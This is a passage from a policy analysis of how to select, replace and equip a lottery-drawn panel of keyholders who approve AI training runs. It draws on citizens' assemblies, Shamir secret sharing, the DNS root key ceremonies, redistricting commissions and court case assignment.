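The chair gains nothing by trying different values of *R*, because the lottery numbers do not exist yet when the chair publishes the end of the chain. Members can't tell who would succeed them. One seat may need several redraws. The IETF had 267 volunteers for its 2022 committee, and one of the first ten people drawn did not confirm in time. The 11th declined, the 12th had the same sponsor as two people already chosen, and the 13th also declined. The seat went to the 14th, and Eastlake calculates that the new method would have needed three redraws to fill it.

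But the chair knows the whole hash chain. Once the lottery numbers are out, the chair can calculate every later redraw, so the chain hides the order of replacements from the chair no better than a published list of reserves would. A keyholder organiser in the same position could wait until a friend was next and then find a reason to remove a member.

Eastlake uses redraws only for people who decline or do not answer. When the chair rules somebody ineligible, the next name on the original list takes the seat. This makes sense if the concern is that members will choose their own successors. But a keyholder organiser might be the one ruling on eligibility, and would know from the list who benefited. Every keyholder vacancy should therefore lead to a fresh draw.

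When IETF members discussed such schemes, Rescorla (2023), in *On 3797 alternatives*, suggested that several people commit to secret values, all of which would be needed for a redraw. As in other commit-and-reveal schemes, one honest participant would be enough to prevent rigging, but any participant could hold up the redraw by withholding their value.

A keyholder panel has more time than the IETF, so it doesn't need secrets. The organiser would declare the vacancy and then name a set of lotteries and a drand round due in the following week, as it did for the first draw. When a member leaves, nobody, including the organiser, would know who the successor will be.

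### Alternates who match the people likely to leave

Many members of citizens' assemblies drop out just before the first meeting or do not appear, often too late for a new draw, so assemblies choose alternates in advance. According to Assos and colleagues, some organisations select an entire second panel and pay its members to attend on the first day, while others seat extra people from groups where they expect dropouts.

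Assos and colleagues collected data from 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. Likely causes include illness, work, transport and childcare, which are harder for people with less money to manage.

An organiser has some influence over these causes. If it held briefings on weekday mornings in a remote town and didn't pay for childcare, many members with insecure jobs or small children would leave without being removed. A fair replacement draw limits what the organiser could gain from this. Suppose it has six friendly members, needs two more, and drives out three of the others. The chance that at least two of the three replacements are friendly is 10 per cent if a fifth of the pool is friendly, and 35 per cent if two-fifths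 is.

The algorithm that Assos and colleagues propose chooses alternates in three steps. It first estimates each member's chance of leaving from past assemblies, as a base rate multiplied by one factor for each of the member's characteristics. It then simulates 300 sets of departures. Finally, it searches for the group of alternates *A* that minimises the average, over the simulated sets of departures *D*, of

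min over *R* ⊆ *A*, |*R*| ≤ |*D*|: deviation((*K* ∖ *D*) ∪ *R*),

where *K* is the original panel and *R* is the set of alternates who actually step in. The deviation adds up how many people the repaired panel is above or below each quota, divided by that quota's maximum.

Suppose a keyholder panel must have four members under 35 and eight older ones. Each younger member has a 30 per cent chance of leaving, and each older one a 3 per cent chance. The organiser can afford two alternates. Two younger alternates would have a 72 per cent chance of being enough to replace everyone who left with someone from the same age group. One alternate from each group would have a 64 per cent chance, and two older ones only 24 per cent. Choosing alternates to match the panel's age mix would therefore lower the chance, because at least one of them would be older.

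In a test that treated the estimated chances of members leaving as correct, a group of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as choosing from the whole remaining pool. The results were less clear for actual departures at the three American assemblies. No method was best every time, although the two simpler methods did worst for most numbers of alternates. The estimates rest on little data, because only seven of the 25 assemblies had records consistent enough to use.

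The algorithm assumes that members leave independently of one another. This is reasonable when they leave because of illness or childcare, but it fails if an organiser or a foreign government pressures several keyholders at once.

### A representative successor or an unpredictable one

For keyholders, the method's larger weakness is that it contains no lottery. Assos and colleagues acknowledge that its deterministic choice of alternates could make the selection easier to manipulate. Anyone with the pool file and the estimates could work out who the alternates would be. A volunteer who knew which characteristics the panel was likely to lose could claim to have them.

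Maya Pal Gambhir, Bailey Flanigan and Aaron Roth tested a version of the method that selects a whole panel instead of alternates. Their paper, *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, reports that in all six Australian assemblies they studied, this version made some people certain to be selected and gave others no chance.

Their own algorithm also picks a panel that should still be representative after some members leave, but the organiser sets a lower limit α and an upper limit β for everyone's selection probability. The program first gives each volunteer a fraction of a seat between α and β. It chooses the fractions **p** that solve

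min over **p** ∈ [α, β]^*n*, max over δ: the average loss after departures drawn from δ,

where *n* is the size of the pool and the loss is the largest amount by which the remaining panel misses any quota, relative to that quota's maximum. The pattern of departures, δ, is the worst that an imaginary opponent could devise, as long as each person's chance of leaving stays within a set margin of its estimate. The opponent may make people leave together, so the method allows for the kind of coordinated pressure that Assos and colleagues' model leaves out, although the experiments used independent departures to keep the calculation manageable. A random rounding step then turns fractions into whole people. Somebody with 0.3 of a seat has a 30 per cent chance of selection.

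In their experiments, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth began with almost equal chances of selection and gradually loosened the limits on those chances until some people were certain to be chosen. The largest miss on any quota shrank fairly steadily, by a total of between 30 and 80 per cent of the quota's maximum. Loosening the limits therefore made the panel more representative but also more predictable.

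Selecting extra members at the start has another drawback for keyholders. If 15 people held keys because three were expected to leave, and eight approvals were still enough, an organiser with 40 per cent of the pool would initially have a 21 per cent chance of controlling approvals, compared with 5.7 per cent on a panel of 12. To prevent this, the law would have to raise the threshold to ten and then lower it as people left. The rounding step also does more damage when quotas are small or tight.

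A panel of 12 can avoid most of this trade-off when replacing members, because its quotas have to be loose anyway. If each group in the imaginary country's quota table starts in the middle of its range, any of the 108 remaining volunteers could take the first vacant seat without breaking a quota, and a random draw would give each a less than 1 per cent chance. If the organiser insisted on a replacement of the same sex, age group, education and region as the person who left, it would have three candidates on average and sometimes only one.

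Fewer people are eligible to fill later vacancies. A quota of exactly three public employees would also restrict the draw to public employees whenever one of them left, but a pool that matched the public would still contain about 27 of them. The rule could be to draw from everyone whose selection would keep the panel within its quotas, and to widen the quota limits in a preset order if fewer than ten people qualify.

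### Leaving the seat empty

Leaving vacancies unfilled prevents an organiser from giving the places to friends. Laffoy stopped replacing members for a time after the February 2017 meeting, when she decided that newcomers could not catch up on the material with two weekends of meetings on abortion left. Only 95 members were due to attend in April.

An empty seat on a keyholder panel counts as a no vote, so vacancies matter more than they do on an advisory body, where four empty seats among 99 make little difference. If one of the panel's 12 seats is empty, four refusals block a run instead of five. With ten members three refusals are enough, and with eight members any one of them has a veto. An organiser with four friendly members would therefore gain a veto as soon as any other member left.

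Lowering the threshold to two-thirds of the remaining members would not solve the problem. Once three members had gone, the remaining nine would need only six approvals, so an organiser with six friendly members among them would control approvals without appointing anyone.

A seat should stay empty only for the few weeks that a fresh draw takes. If eight of the remaining eleven members approve a run during that time, the approval can stand, because a twelfth member could not have changed it. A refusal should not be final until the new member has voted. A cluster that needs renewed permission every week could not wait that long, so it would need a stand-in, drawn at random at the start of the term, to serve until the new member arrived.

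### Who may declare a seat vacant

The Irish Assembly also replaced a member because he had belonged to a group campaigning for abortion rights. He told Laffoy about this at the first meeting, on 15 October 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly member replaced over role with pro-choice group*. The Wexford Echo (2016) reported that he was no longer active in the group and had last campaigned four years earlier.

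Members could hold opinions on abortion, but RED C asked all recruits twice whether they were, had been or intended to be advocates for a group campaigning on one of the Assembly's topics, and anyone who said yes was excluded. People on both sides of the abortion debate criticised the outcome. Mattie McGrath, a member of parliament, asked how RED C could have let a high-profile campaigner through. The Abortion Rights Campaign objected in *Membership of a pro-choice group not fair grounds for dismissal say campaign* that the man's membership dated from 2012.

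The rule at least existed before anybody knew whom it would affect, but it had more than one version. The Assembly's note on its method excluded members of advocacy groups, so someone whose membership had lapsed could still qualify, while RED C's question also ruled out past advocates. The Irish Times wrote both that the man had stepped down and that the Assembly had replaced him, so it is unclear whether he resigned. A keyholder law should treat resignation and removal separately, because only a removed member has a decision to appeal.

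The man lost his seat because he was honest. A member who kept quiet would have stayed, and so might one whose past the organisers knew about and chose to ignore. A keyholder organiser could exploit this by collecting awkward facts during the background checks, letting the people concerned into the pool, and bringing up the facts when it needed a vacancy. So after the draw, nobody should lose a seat over anything the organiser knew beforehand or could have learned from its own checks, unless the organiser proves that the member deliberately lied.

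The other grounds for removal should be events that outsiders can confirm, such as a conviction for taking bribes, a new job at a licensed AI developer, or loss of the right to vote. "Unreliability" or "loss of confidence" would let the organiser remove almost anyone. Eastlake's draft drops people whom the chair can't reach by a deadline, even if this is not their fault, but it applies to people who have not yet taken their seats. Failure to respond is a harder case for serving keyholders, because one who opposes a run can block it by staying silent, and an organiser could call that neglect of duty. Keyholders should therefore sign their refusals as well as their approvals, so that a refusal isn't treated as absence. The organiser should also have to prove that its messages arrived.

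The organiser should be able to request a removal but not decide it. A court could hear the case within two weeks, with one appeal, and the member would normally keep the seat until the case was over. Given strong evidence of bribery, the court could suspend the member's key at once, and the rule for empty seats would apply in the meantime. The organiser would wait until after the appeal to cancel the key permanently and name the lotteries that would supply the random numbers for the replacement draw. If those numbers came out earlier, the organiser would know who stood to gain the seat while it was still arguing for the removal.

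Resignations need a check too, because it may be easier to threaten a keyholder into leaving than to persuade a court to remove one. Before a resignation takes effect, a judge should ask the member in private whether anyone has offered them money or pressured them.

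## Giving working keys to the people drawn

Unlike a citizens' assembly, a keyholder panel cannot start work as soon as its members arrive. The chips check keys rather than people, so somebody first has to give each of the 12 members a key that the cluster accepts. Whoever does this can undo a fair draw. An organiser that registered its own keys in place of eight members' keys would control every approval, even if none of the 12 members were on its side. If it cancelled five members' keys, it could block every run. If it kept copies of eight keys, it could sign approvals whenever it liked, and the members might never notice because their own keys would still work.

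### One key in 12 shares

The cluster could accept signatures from a single private key, which the keyholders would hold in pieces. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to split a key so that a chosen number of pieces rebuilds it and any fewer reveal nothing. The paper starts with a puzzle about 11 scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Twelve keyholders with a threshold of eight would need 792 locks and 330 keys each.

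Shamir's method, called secret sharing, uses points on a curve instead. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to rebuild it. We choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 9*x*, and give the three people one point each, (1, 16), (2, 25) and (3, 34). Any two people can work out the key because two points determine the line, but one person alone can't because a single point is consistent with every possible key.

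For a threshold of eight, the line becomes a curve with seven random coefficients:

*q*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₇*x*⁷,

where *K* is the key. The 12 keyholders receive *q*(1) to *q*(12). Any eight of these shares determine the curve and therefore *K*. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes every value of *K* equally likely to somebody with seven shares. More computing power would not help, because seven shares contain no information about the key.

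The panel can lose four shares and still rebuild the key, but if it loses a fifth, the key cannot be recovered. An organiser would therefore want a backup, but anyone who held a complete backup could sign alone.

### Who has seen the whole key

The textbook *Cryptography* uses the term "dealer" for the person who chooses the curve. The dealer builds the curve around the key, so he or she knows the key and could approve runs without any keyholder. Shamir also points out that new shares can be added without changing the existing ones, which is convenient when a company hires an executive. But it also means that 12 keyholders could not tell from their own shares whether the dealer had made a thirteenth, or whether somebody had received several. In one of Shamir's examples, three shares are enough to sign a company's cheques, and the president holds three.

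Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Each member picks a secret line (or, for a threshold of eight, a curve) and sends every member one point on it. Each member then adds up the numbers they received.

| | Secret line | Number for person 1 | Number for person 2 | Number for person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 picks | 2 + *x* | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Person 2 picks | 4 + 3*x* | 7 | 10 | 13 |
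| Person 3 picks | 1 + 5*x* | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Total | 7 + 9*x* | 16 | 25 | 34 |

The totals are the same shares as before, and the key is again 7, but nobody chose it or has seen it. In practice the members also publish commitments to their curves, so everyone can check that the numbers are consistent.

The members can use the key without seeing it. In Shamir's cheque example, a machine reads three cards, makes a temporary copy of the whole key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Newer schemes, such as the one drand uses, combine partial signatures instead, so they don't need a copy of the whole key.

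None of this shows who took part. If the organiser ran all 12 computers itself, distributed key generation would still work, and the organiser would have every share.

### New members and old shares

When a keyholder leaves, the others can use resharing to change all the shares without changing the key. In the small example, they could add the line 4*x*, which passes through zero, to get 7 + 13*x*. The shares become 20, 33 and 46. Somebody who combined person 1's old share, 16, with person 2's new one, 33, would get −1 instead of the key, 7. To bring in a new member without a dealer, at least eight current members each split their share among the new panel, whose members combine the parts into new shares.

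A departed member's share then no longer works with the new ones. But eight people who kept their shares from the same period could still rebuild the key after they had all left, so the cluster should change to a completely new key when a panel's term ends.

A worse drawback of resharing for this purpose is that outsiders can't see it. The cluster checks signatures against the same public key whoever holds the shares, so if the organiser gave a share to the wrong person, nothing stored in the chips would change.

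### Twelve keys on a public list

A simpler arrangement uses 12 separate keys and has the chips count valid signatures. Each keyholder creates a private key on their own device and publishes the matching public key, which goes on the list stored in the chips. There is no master key to split, so there is no dealer. Replacing a member changes one line of the list, and everyone can see the change.

The public can also see who signed. This fits the rule that keyholders sign their refusals, but it lets a member who took a bribe prove they voted as promised. A combined signature can look the same whichever eight members made it. Listing members publicly by seat number instead of name would give them some protection from strangers, though not from anyone who already knew them.

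For a panel of 12, the list is the better choice because the main danger is that the wrong people get keys, and a list makes that much easier to detect. But whoever can change the list in the chips can choose the keyholders, so this power still needs to be controlled.

### The root zone's key ceremonies

The closest working precedent is in the domain name system, which turns internet names into numerical addresses. Its top level, the root zone, has a signing key that computers around the world use to check that answers are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and numbers, manages the key through an affiliate that performs the functions known as IANA. Staff and outside volunteers usually meet four times a year to use the key at one of two secure sites, in Virginia and California.

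IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to reach and activate the signing key. An administrator and a witness enter the safe room together, two controllers open the two safes, and three Crypto Officers open deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the signing hardware. Each site has seven Crypto Officers, outsiders whom ICANN calls Trusted Community Representatives, and they keep the metal keys to the boxes.

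Seven other representatives hold shares of the key that encrypts the backup, and any five of them can rebuild that key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a sealed device generates the encryption key and exports it only in shares, and no person or organisation may ever hold the whole key. The device acts as the dealer, so the representatives have to trust it and the people who set it up.

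IANA designed these combinations so that the chance of a colluding group is below one in a million if 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest. By the same sort of calculation, the chance that at least eight of 12 keyholders would be dishonest is about one in 62 million. But this treats each person's honesty as independent of the others', which would be wrong if an organiser had chosen them for their loyalty.

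IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live. For the August 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* offers the planned script, an annotated copy, footage from three audit cameras, the signing computer's software with its hash, and the logs. These records would be useful even if nobody ever cheated. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, an officer writes that a 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without exceptions to the script. If small departures are that common, observers need a record of them to notice an unusual one.

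The choice of people is much less open. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* allows anyone to apply unless they belong to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. When a place becomes vacant, IANA does not hold a lottery. It reviews the applications for integrity, judgement, knowledge and diversity, then runs background checks. It publishes the names of those it selects but keeps its discussions of candidates confidential. By this report's test, IANA could choose different people if it wanted to, so the ceremonies are a precedent for handling keys but not for taking the choice of keyholders away from the organiser.

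IANA also has discretion over replacements. Officers have no fixed term, but IANA may retire them after five years, normally no more than one per ceremony and starting with the longest-serving. An outgoing officer hands over their credentials at a final ceremony. In 2025, three officers who had served since 2010 left, two at the February ceremony and one in November. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 12 people in the reserve pool, seven of whom joined that year, and shows no new officers in 2026. Four of the 21 active representatives have served since 2010. A keyholder law should set fixed terms, because an organiser that decides when people retire can keep the ones it likes.

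The main change in 2026 was to the key itself. The new one appeared in the root zone in January 2025 and took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the change went to plan, although ICANN was assessing problems reported on some systems. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that many computers accept a new key automatically, but only after they have seen it signed by the current key for some time.

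### Tying the keys to the draw

A keyholder scheme could copy the waiting period but should not let the outgoing panel approve its successors. Five members could refuse to sign and so block any panel they disliked. A better method would fix the keys before anyone knows who will be drawn:

1. Each volunteer creates a key pair on joining the pool and adds the public key to their record. They should choose the device themselves, because an organiser that handed out devices with keys already on them would be a dealer.
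2. The organiser freezes the records and publishes commitments to them, as described earlier. Volunteers check their entries, including the key.
3. The draw selects 12 records, and with them 12 keys. The published result lists those keys, the threshold of eight, and the dates when the panel's term starts and ends.
4. The 12 people come to a filmed ceremony, where auditors check their identities. Each signs a fresh random message to prove that they have the private key.
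5. After two weeks in public, the new list goes to the chips, which accept those 12 keys and no others.

Several institutions should have to sign the list before the chips accept it. These could be the same four institutions that record the frozen pool, which include a court and the largest opposition party. They would only check that the list matches the result of the draw. If three of the four had to sign, any two honest institutions could block a false list by refusing, while a single refusal would not be enough to block any list. Two institutions could still leave the cluster without keyholders by refusing to sign a correct list, but their refusal would be public.

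Any update to the software that checks the list should require the same signatures, since anyone who could replace that software could ignore the list.

Later changes need a public log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. Each entry would give the seat, the old key, the new key, and the draw or court decision behind the change. The chips would reject any list that was not in the log. Keyholders could check the log for changes to their own seats, and a monthly test signature would reveal a lost or cancelled key before an important vote. IANA runs a similar check once a year, when holders of backup shares must prove they still have them.

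Cancelling a key needs its own rule because it has the same effect as leaving the seat empty. A keyholder who loses a device should be able to suspend their own key at once and, after an identity check, register another for the same seat. Anyone else should be able to cancel a key only with the court decision that removes or suspends the member.

### Emergency powers

IANA can act without its officers under rules it publishes. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers three kinds of disaster: IANA cannot sign in time, somebody has stolen or worked out the private key, or all the hardware that holds it has failed. If the officers cannot come and existing signatures are about to expire, staff may drill open the deposit boxes. If neither site is available, they may create a temporary key elsewhere. They must film their work and write attestations,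 then hold a new ceremony once normal conditions return.

IANA has the boxes and could open them, though it would be hard to do so secretly. The officers' control therefore depends on rules and witnesses as much as on cryptography.

IANA held fewer ceremonies during the pandemic. Its *Root KSK Ceremonies* records that IANA signed for three quarters at once in April 2020 and again in February 2021. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* adds that remote attendance replaced in-person meetings. Signing ahead kept the system working but gave the officers fewer occasions to object.

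IANA has a strong reason for these powers, because if the root zone's signatures expired, computers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers. A delayed training run rarely does comparable harm. A keyholder law should therefore let nobody approve a run without eight signatures. If the cluster also ran hospital systems or other public services, the panel could sign time-limited permits for those services in advance.

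An emergency power to stop a run is easier to justify, since the panel might need days to meet. But an official who could stop any run indefinitely would have a veto, whoever won the lottery. A halt could lapse after seven days unless five keyholders signed to extend it, the same number who could have refused the run. The law should allow only one halt per run unless the panel agrees to more, so that the official can't order another when the first lapses.

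The law should list every such power and state who may use it, on what grounds and for how long. Each use should go into the public log immediately, even if the reasons must stay secret for a time. Auditors should report as a fault any way of starting or stopping the cluster that is not on the list, including one the chip maker kept for repairs.

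## Who appoints, checks and can overrule the organiser

Checks on a lottery work only if somebody carries them out. In Kent County, nobody compared the two numbers that would have exposed the missing names for months. A checker needs access to the records, a right to complain, and a body that can stop or annul the draw. The organiser should not be able to choose the checker or the members of that body.

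### California's redistricting commission

The closest precedents for a keyholder panel are American commissions that redraw electoral districts. Their maps are binding, political parties have a great deal to gain from them, and a lottery fills some or all of the seats. California's voters created theirs in 2008. California Government Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021) sets out how to fill its 14 seats:

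1. The State Auditor, who normally audits public agencies, invites applications from all registered voters. The auditor removes anyone with a conflict of interest, such as people who have run for state or federal office, worked for a party or lobbied in the past ten years.
2. The auditor draws three independent auditors by lot, one from each of the two largest parties and one from neither. They choose 60 of the most qualified applicants, 20 from each of those groups, and may not discuss them with legislators.
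3. The four party leaders in the legislature may each strike two names from each group of 20, or 24 names in all.
4. The State Auditor draws eight commissioners from the names that remain.
5. Those eight choose the other six. At least five must agree, including two from each large party and one from neither.

In 2020 the legislative leaders used all 24 strikes and one applicant withdrew, which left 35 names, according to the California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2020). The three auditors had interviewed applicants in public meetings, but the leaders met in private and sent the State Auditor a memo. Struck applicants cannot appeal, under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 2 § 60852* (2009). The State Auditor can send the list back only if the leaders have struck too many names.

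Casellas, Minta and Grose (2020), in *The California Citizens Redistricting Commission*, traced how each step changed the applicant pool. Latinos submitted 13.4 per cent of the completed applications but made up 23.3 per cent of the 60 finalists, so the three auditors made the pool more representative. The leaders then struck seven of the 14 Latino finalists, a larger share than they struck from any other group, and the draw picked no Latinos. Casellas and colleagues could not find out which leader had struck whom, or why. They recommended that California make the strikes more open or consider abolishing them.

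They also argue that without the strikes the draw would probably have picked at least one Latino, but this was also probable with the strikes. If we ignore the separate party groups, the chance of drawing no Latinos was about 10 per cent from the original 60 names and 13 per cent from the remaining 35. The result was mostly bad luck, although the Los Angeles Times' *Good system for redistricting, bad outcome to panel selection* said the lottery had "failed miserably". The first eight commissioners then corrected it by choosing six more people, four of them Latino.

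Strikes could do more harm on a keyholder panel. If 24 of 60 finalists are friendly to the organiser and a plain draw fills all 12 seats, the organiser has a 3.9 per cent chance of controlling approvals. If all four leaders sided with the organiser and struck 24 people who were not friendly to it, that chance would rise to 65 per cent. If two leaders struck 12 such people and the other two struck 12 friendly ones, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. Strikes therefore restrain the organiser only if its rivals hold half of them, and party leaders who oppose each other on most things may still agree about AI.

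Letting the first members choose the rest is risky too. Suppose a lottery filled seven of the 12 keyholder seats and those seven chose the other five by simple majority. Four members friendly to the organiser could then choose five more and control approvals. If 40 per cent of the pool were friendly, they could gain control this way 29 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent if the lottery filled every seat. California's rule that some members of each party must agree makes this harder, but it works only because voters register their party, and there is no similar register of who is friendly to a keyholder organiser.

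### Michigan's commission

In 2018 Michigan's voters created a commission that leaves less to judgement. The secretary of state, who also runs elections, mails applications to randomly chosen voters, and other voters may apply too. More than 9,300 people applied in 2020. A weighted draw, with no ranking by merit, picks 200 applicants who roughly match the state's population. The party leaders strike up to 20, and a final draw fills all 13 seats. Another draw from the same pool fills any vacancy.

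| | California | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | State Auditor | Secretary of state, whom voters elect on a party ticket |
| Who screens applicants | The auditor for conflicts of interest, then three auditors for merit | The secretary of state, for eligibility only |
| Names that party leaders may strike | 24 of 60 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Seats filled by lot | 8 of 14 | 13 of 13 |
| Seats filled by choice | 6, by the first eight members | None |
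| Separate hands with some discretion | 4: the State Auditor, the three auditors, the party leaders and the first eight members | 2: the secretary of state and the party leaders |

In 2020 an accounting firm carried out Michigan's draws, which added a third hand but no discretion.

The offices involved in California's selection process are less separate than they look. The governor picks the State Auditor from a list of three candidates, and the Joint Legislative Audit Committee's *State Auditor Selection Process* shows that a committee of legislators recruits the candidates. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Removal of Panel Members*, the auditor can remove a member of the screening panel who fails to do the job, but must replace that person by lot.

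Involving more bodies does not automatically make a lottery safer. Suppose each of four bodies has an independent one in ten chance of being corrupt. If each makes its own decision about who stays in the pool, as in California, the chance that at least one decision is corrupt is 34 per cent (1 − 0.9^4). If all four must approve the same decision, a corrupt one gets through only if all four are corrupt, a one in 10,000 chance, but any one of them can block an honest decision. If three of the four must approve, as suggested earlier for the list of keys, corrupt bodies have about a one in 270 chance of being able to force a decision through and about a one in 20 chance of being able to block one. A keyholder lottery should therefore have few people making choices and several checking the same choice.

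Courts have mostly ruled on the commissions' rules and maps, not on the lotteries that chose their members. A federal appeals court upheld Michigan's ban on recent candidates, lobbyists and their close relatives serving on its commission. In December 2023, federal judges rejected 13 of the commission's Detroit-area districts because it had relied too heavily on race in drawing them. A fair lottery had made the commission independent of the parties, but a court still had to correct its mistakes.

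In 2025 California voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the citizen redistricting commission's congressional map with one that the legislature had drawn. The commission will draw those districts again after the 2030 census, according to *California Citizens Redistricting Commission*. A legislature could similarly leave a keyholder lottery alone but overrule the panel by passing a law that approves a particular training run. To prevent this, the constitution would have to protect the panel's decisions as well as its selection.

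### Who controls the draw of judges

Many courts assign cases at random so that nobody with an interest in a case can choose who decides it. In January 2018 Poland gave this task to software run by its justice ministry. The minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, was also the prosecutor general, so the head of the country's prosecutors controlled the program that picked judges for criminal trials.

The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm. The ePaństwo Foundation, a Polish transparency group, went to court, and in 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information. The ministry then published a description, more than three years after the system had started. Until then, defendants could not check whether an assignment had been rigged, and the ministry could not have proved that it was fair even if it was.

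The ministry kept its power over the draw after a change of government. In autumn 2025 a new justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, changed the rules by regulation, without a vote in parliament. The software would draw only one judge of a three-judge panel, and the head of the court's division would name the other two. The ministry said this would make hearings easier to schedule. Critics objected that a court manager could now choose the majority of a panel. Even if that never happens, one minister was able to cut the draw from three seats to one on his own. A keyholder organiser should therefore have no power to change the rules of its own lottery.

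American courts show that a draw can stop being random even when no minister interferes. In 2015 the law professors Adam Chilton and Marin Levy counted the Republican appointees on thousands of three-judge panels in the federal appeals courts and compared the results with panels that a computer had drawn at random. In some courts, the mix differed from a random one by more than luck could explain. Chilton and Levy did not accuse anyone of rigging the panels. Courts have to schedule around judges' holidays and other duties, and small adjustments of this kind can together make the panels less random.

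The test needed thousands of court panels, and the courts had published the judges' names. A lottery that picks 12 keyholders every year or two would take centuries to produce as much evidence. Outsiders would have to check each draw when it happened, because they could not rely on a pattern across draws to reveal cheating by the organiser later.

### How Austria hired an organiser

A government that hires a contractor to run the lottery still chooses the contractor and writes the contract. Austria's climate council, in which residents drawn by lot recommended climate policies in 2022, shows how this can cause suspicion. The climate ministry, under the Green politician Leonore Gewessler, hired a consortium to organise and moderate the council. Klimarat's *Klimaneutralität bis 2040* (2022), the council's final report, names the consortium's members as ÖGUT, pulswerk and PlanSinn.

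*Austria’s Climate Citizen Council*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, called the council broken from the start. An EU-wide tender had attracted only one bid, and two of the three firms had offices near those of a Green business association. The post also accused the minister of letting two climate activists choose the experts who would address the council.

In a reply to parliament, Gewessler (2022) confirmed that there was only one bid, but wrote that the ministry had advertised the contract in the EU's official journal and that the bid met every criterion. The two supposed activists were academics whom she had asked to assemble 15 scientists from different fields. The addresses are weak evidence, since many firms in the same part of Vienna have nothing to do with the Greens. The single bid is a better reason for concern, because the ministry had nothing to compare it with. A contract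 could attract only one bid because the client wrote the requirements to fit a favourite, but also because few firms could do the work.

The post omitted the fact that Statistics Austria, the national statistics office, had designed and run the lottery instead of the consortium. The office did this for €41,295, while the consortium's contract was worth €995,544. In a second reply, Gewessler (2022) gave these figures and printed the ministry's instructions to the office. The ministry had asked for a range of opinions on the climate crisis, but the office selected people only by seven characteristics, including age, income and region. The members were more worried about climate change than the public was.

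The consortium did have a role in replacing members. After the pandemic delayed the first meeting, 30 of the 100 people selected dropped out. The consortium's secretariat told Statistics Austria whom to replace, and the office picked the reserves who matched them best. The secretariat then deleted any reasons people had given for leaving, citing data protection. There is no evidence that the secretariat pushed anyone out, but nobody can now check. The organiser of a keyholder lottery should have to give members' reasons for leaving to a court under seal.

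The ministry bought publicity for the council through a framework agreement, a contract that lets a client order work from several approved firms. In a third reply, Gewessler (2022) explained that the ministry could give a job directly to whichever of three agencies ranked best, was cheapest, or was best at crisis communication. The ministry's auditors found no fault with the tender. But a client with such an agreement can still choose a firm after the competition is over. A government could keep three lottery companies under contract and give each draw to the most cooperative one without breaking procurement law.

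Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof) examined the council's spending in *Kostentransparenz bei der Medienarbeit* (2024). It criticised about €530,000 of contracts for publicity and support, because their tasks overlapped and the ministry had poor records of what the money paid for. One firm charged €40,480 for work it did before signing its contract. None of this criticism concerned the choice of the consortium.

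Four years after Gewessler itemised the costs of the secretariat and moderators, Spalt (2026) complained in a July parliamentary question, *Intransparente Gesamtkosten und methodische Fragen zur Zusammensetzung des Klimarats*, that they were still unknown. Publishing the facts lets other people judge whether a critic is right, even when it does not satisfy the critic.

When asked who was observing the council as they would an election, Gewessler replied that the comparison was wrong because the council could only make recommendations. The organiser of a keyholder panel could not give that answer, because the panel's powers would be binding. The organiser's contract should need approval from both the government and the opposition before the tender opens. If several firms qualify, the client could draw lots between them, as California does for its screening auditors. If only one firm bids,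 a public body should do the work instead.

### Who should run the lottery

A government agency is the most convenient organiser because it has the population register and can require people to reply. Voters and courts can also hold it to account. However, a government may want to use the cluster itself. Elstub and Khoban, in *Citizens’ assemblies*, note that public authorities often control an assembly's design, and that critics accuse them of using assemblies to legitimise decisions they have already made. *Gatekeepers or Guardians* reports a similar problem in Ireland, where the interests of the commissioning bodies influenced assemblies from the outset. A statistics office is further from politics than a ministry, but Austria's statistics office still worked under a ministry's instructions.

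An AI company could start running the lottery before any law existed, and it would understand the hardware best. Facebook set up a comparable body in 2020, the Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts. Facebook chose four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. The board has often ruled against Facebook, which is evidence that people can be independent of the company that picked them. But Facebook loses very little when it is overruled on a post, while a refused training run could cost an AI developer billions. A company with that much at stake should provide technical help and have no part in the selection.

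Courts and electoral commissions have more experience of acting impartially. An electoral commission also has a voter register and is used to letting rival parties watch its work. But politicians often appoint the members of these bodies, and in Poland a minister controlled the courts' own lottery. A court that runs the draw cannot credibly hear complaints about it. In Kent County, the judge who accepted a wrong explanation for the skewed jury pool belonged to the system being challenged.

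Specialist contractors know the most about lotteries and would lose their reputation if caught cheating, but they depend on the client for their next contract. When some of RED C's recruits for the Irish assembly turned out to have been improperly recruited, the company audited itself. A contractor is a good choice for sending letters and running software, provided the client cannot cancel the contract because it dislikes the panel.

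When several bodies that distrust one another run the lottery together, a citizen needs to trust only one or two of them, rather than a single organiser. But sharing control is slower, and a body that expects to lose can obstruct the rest. The bodies may also share an interest that the public does not. For example, two parties might both want a national AI project to go ahead, so both might exclude the people most likely to question it.

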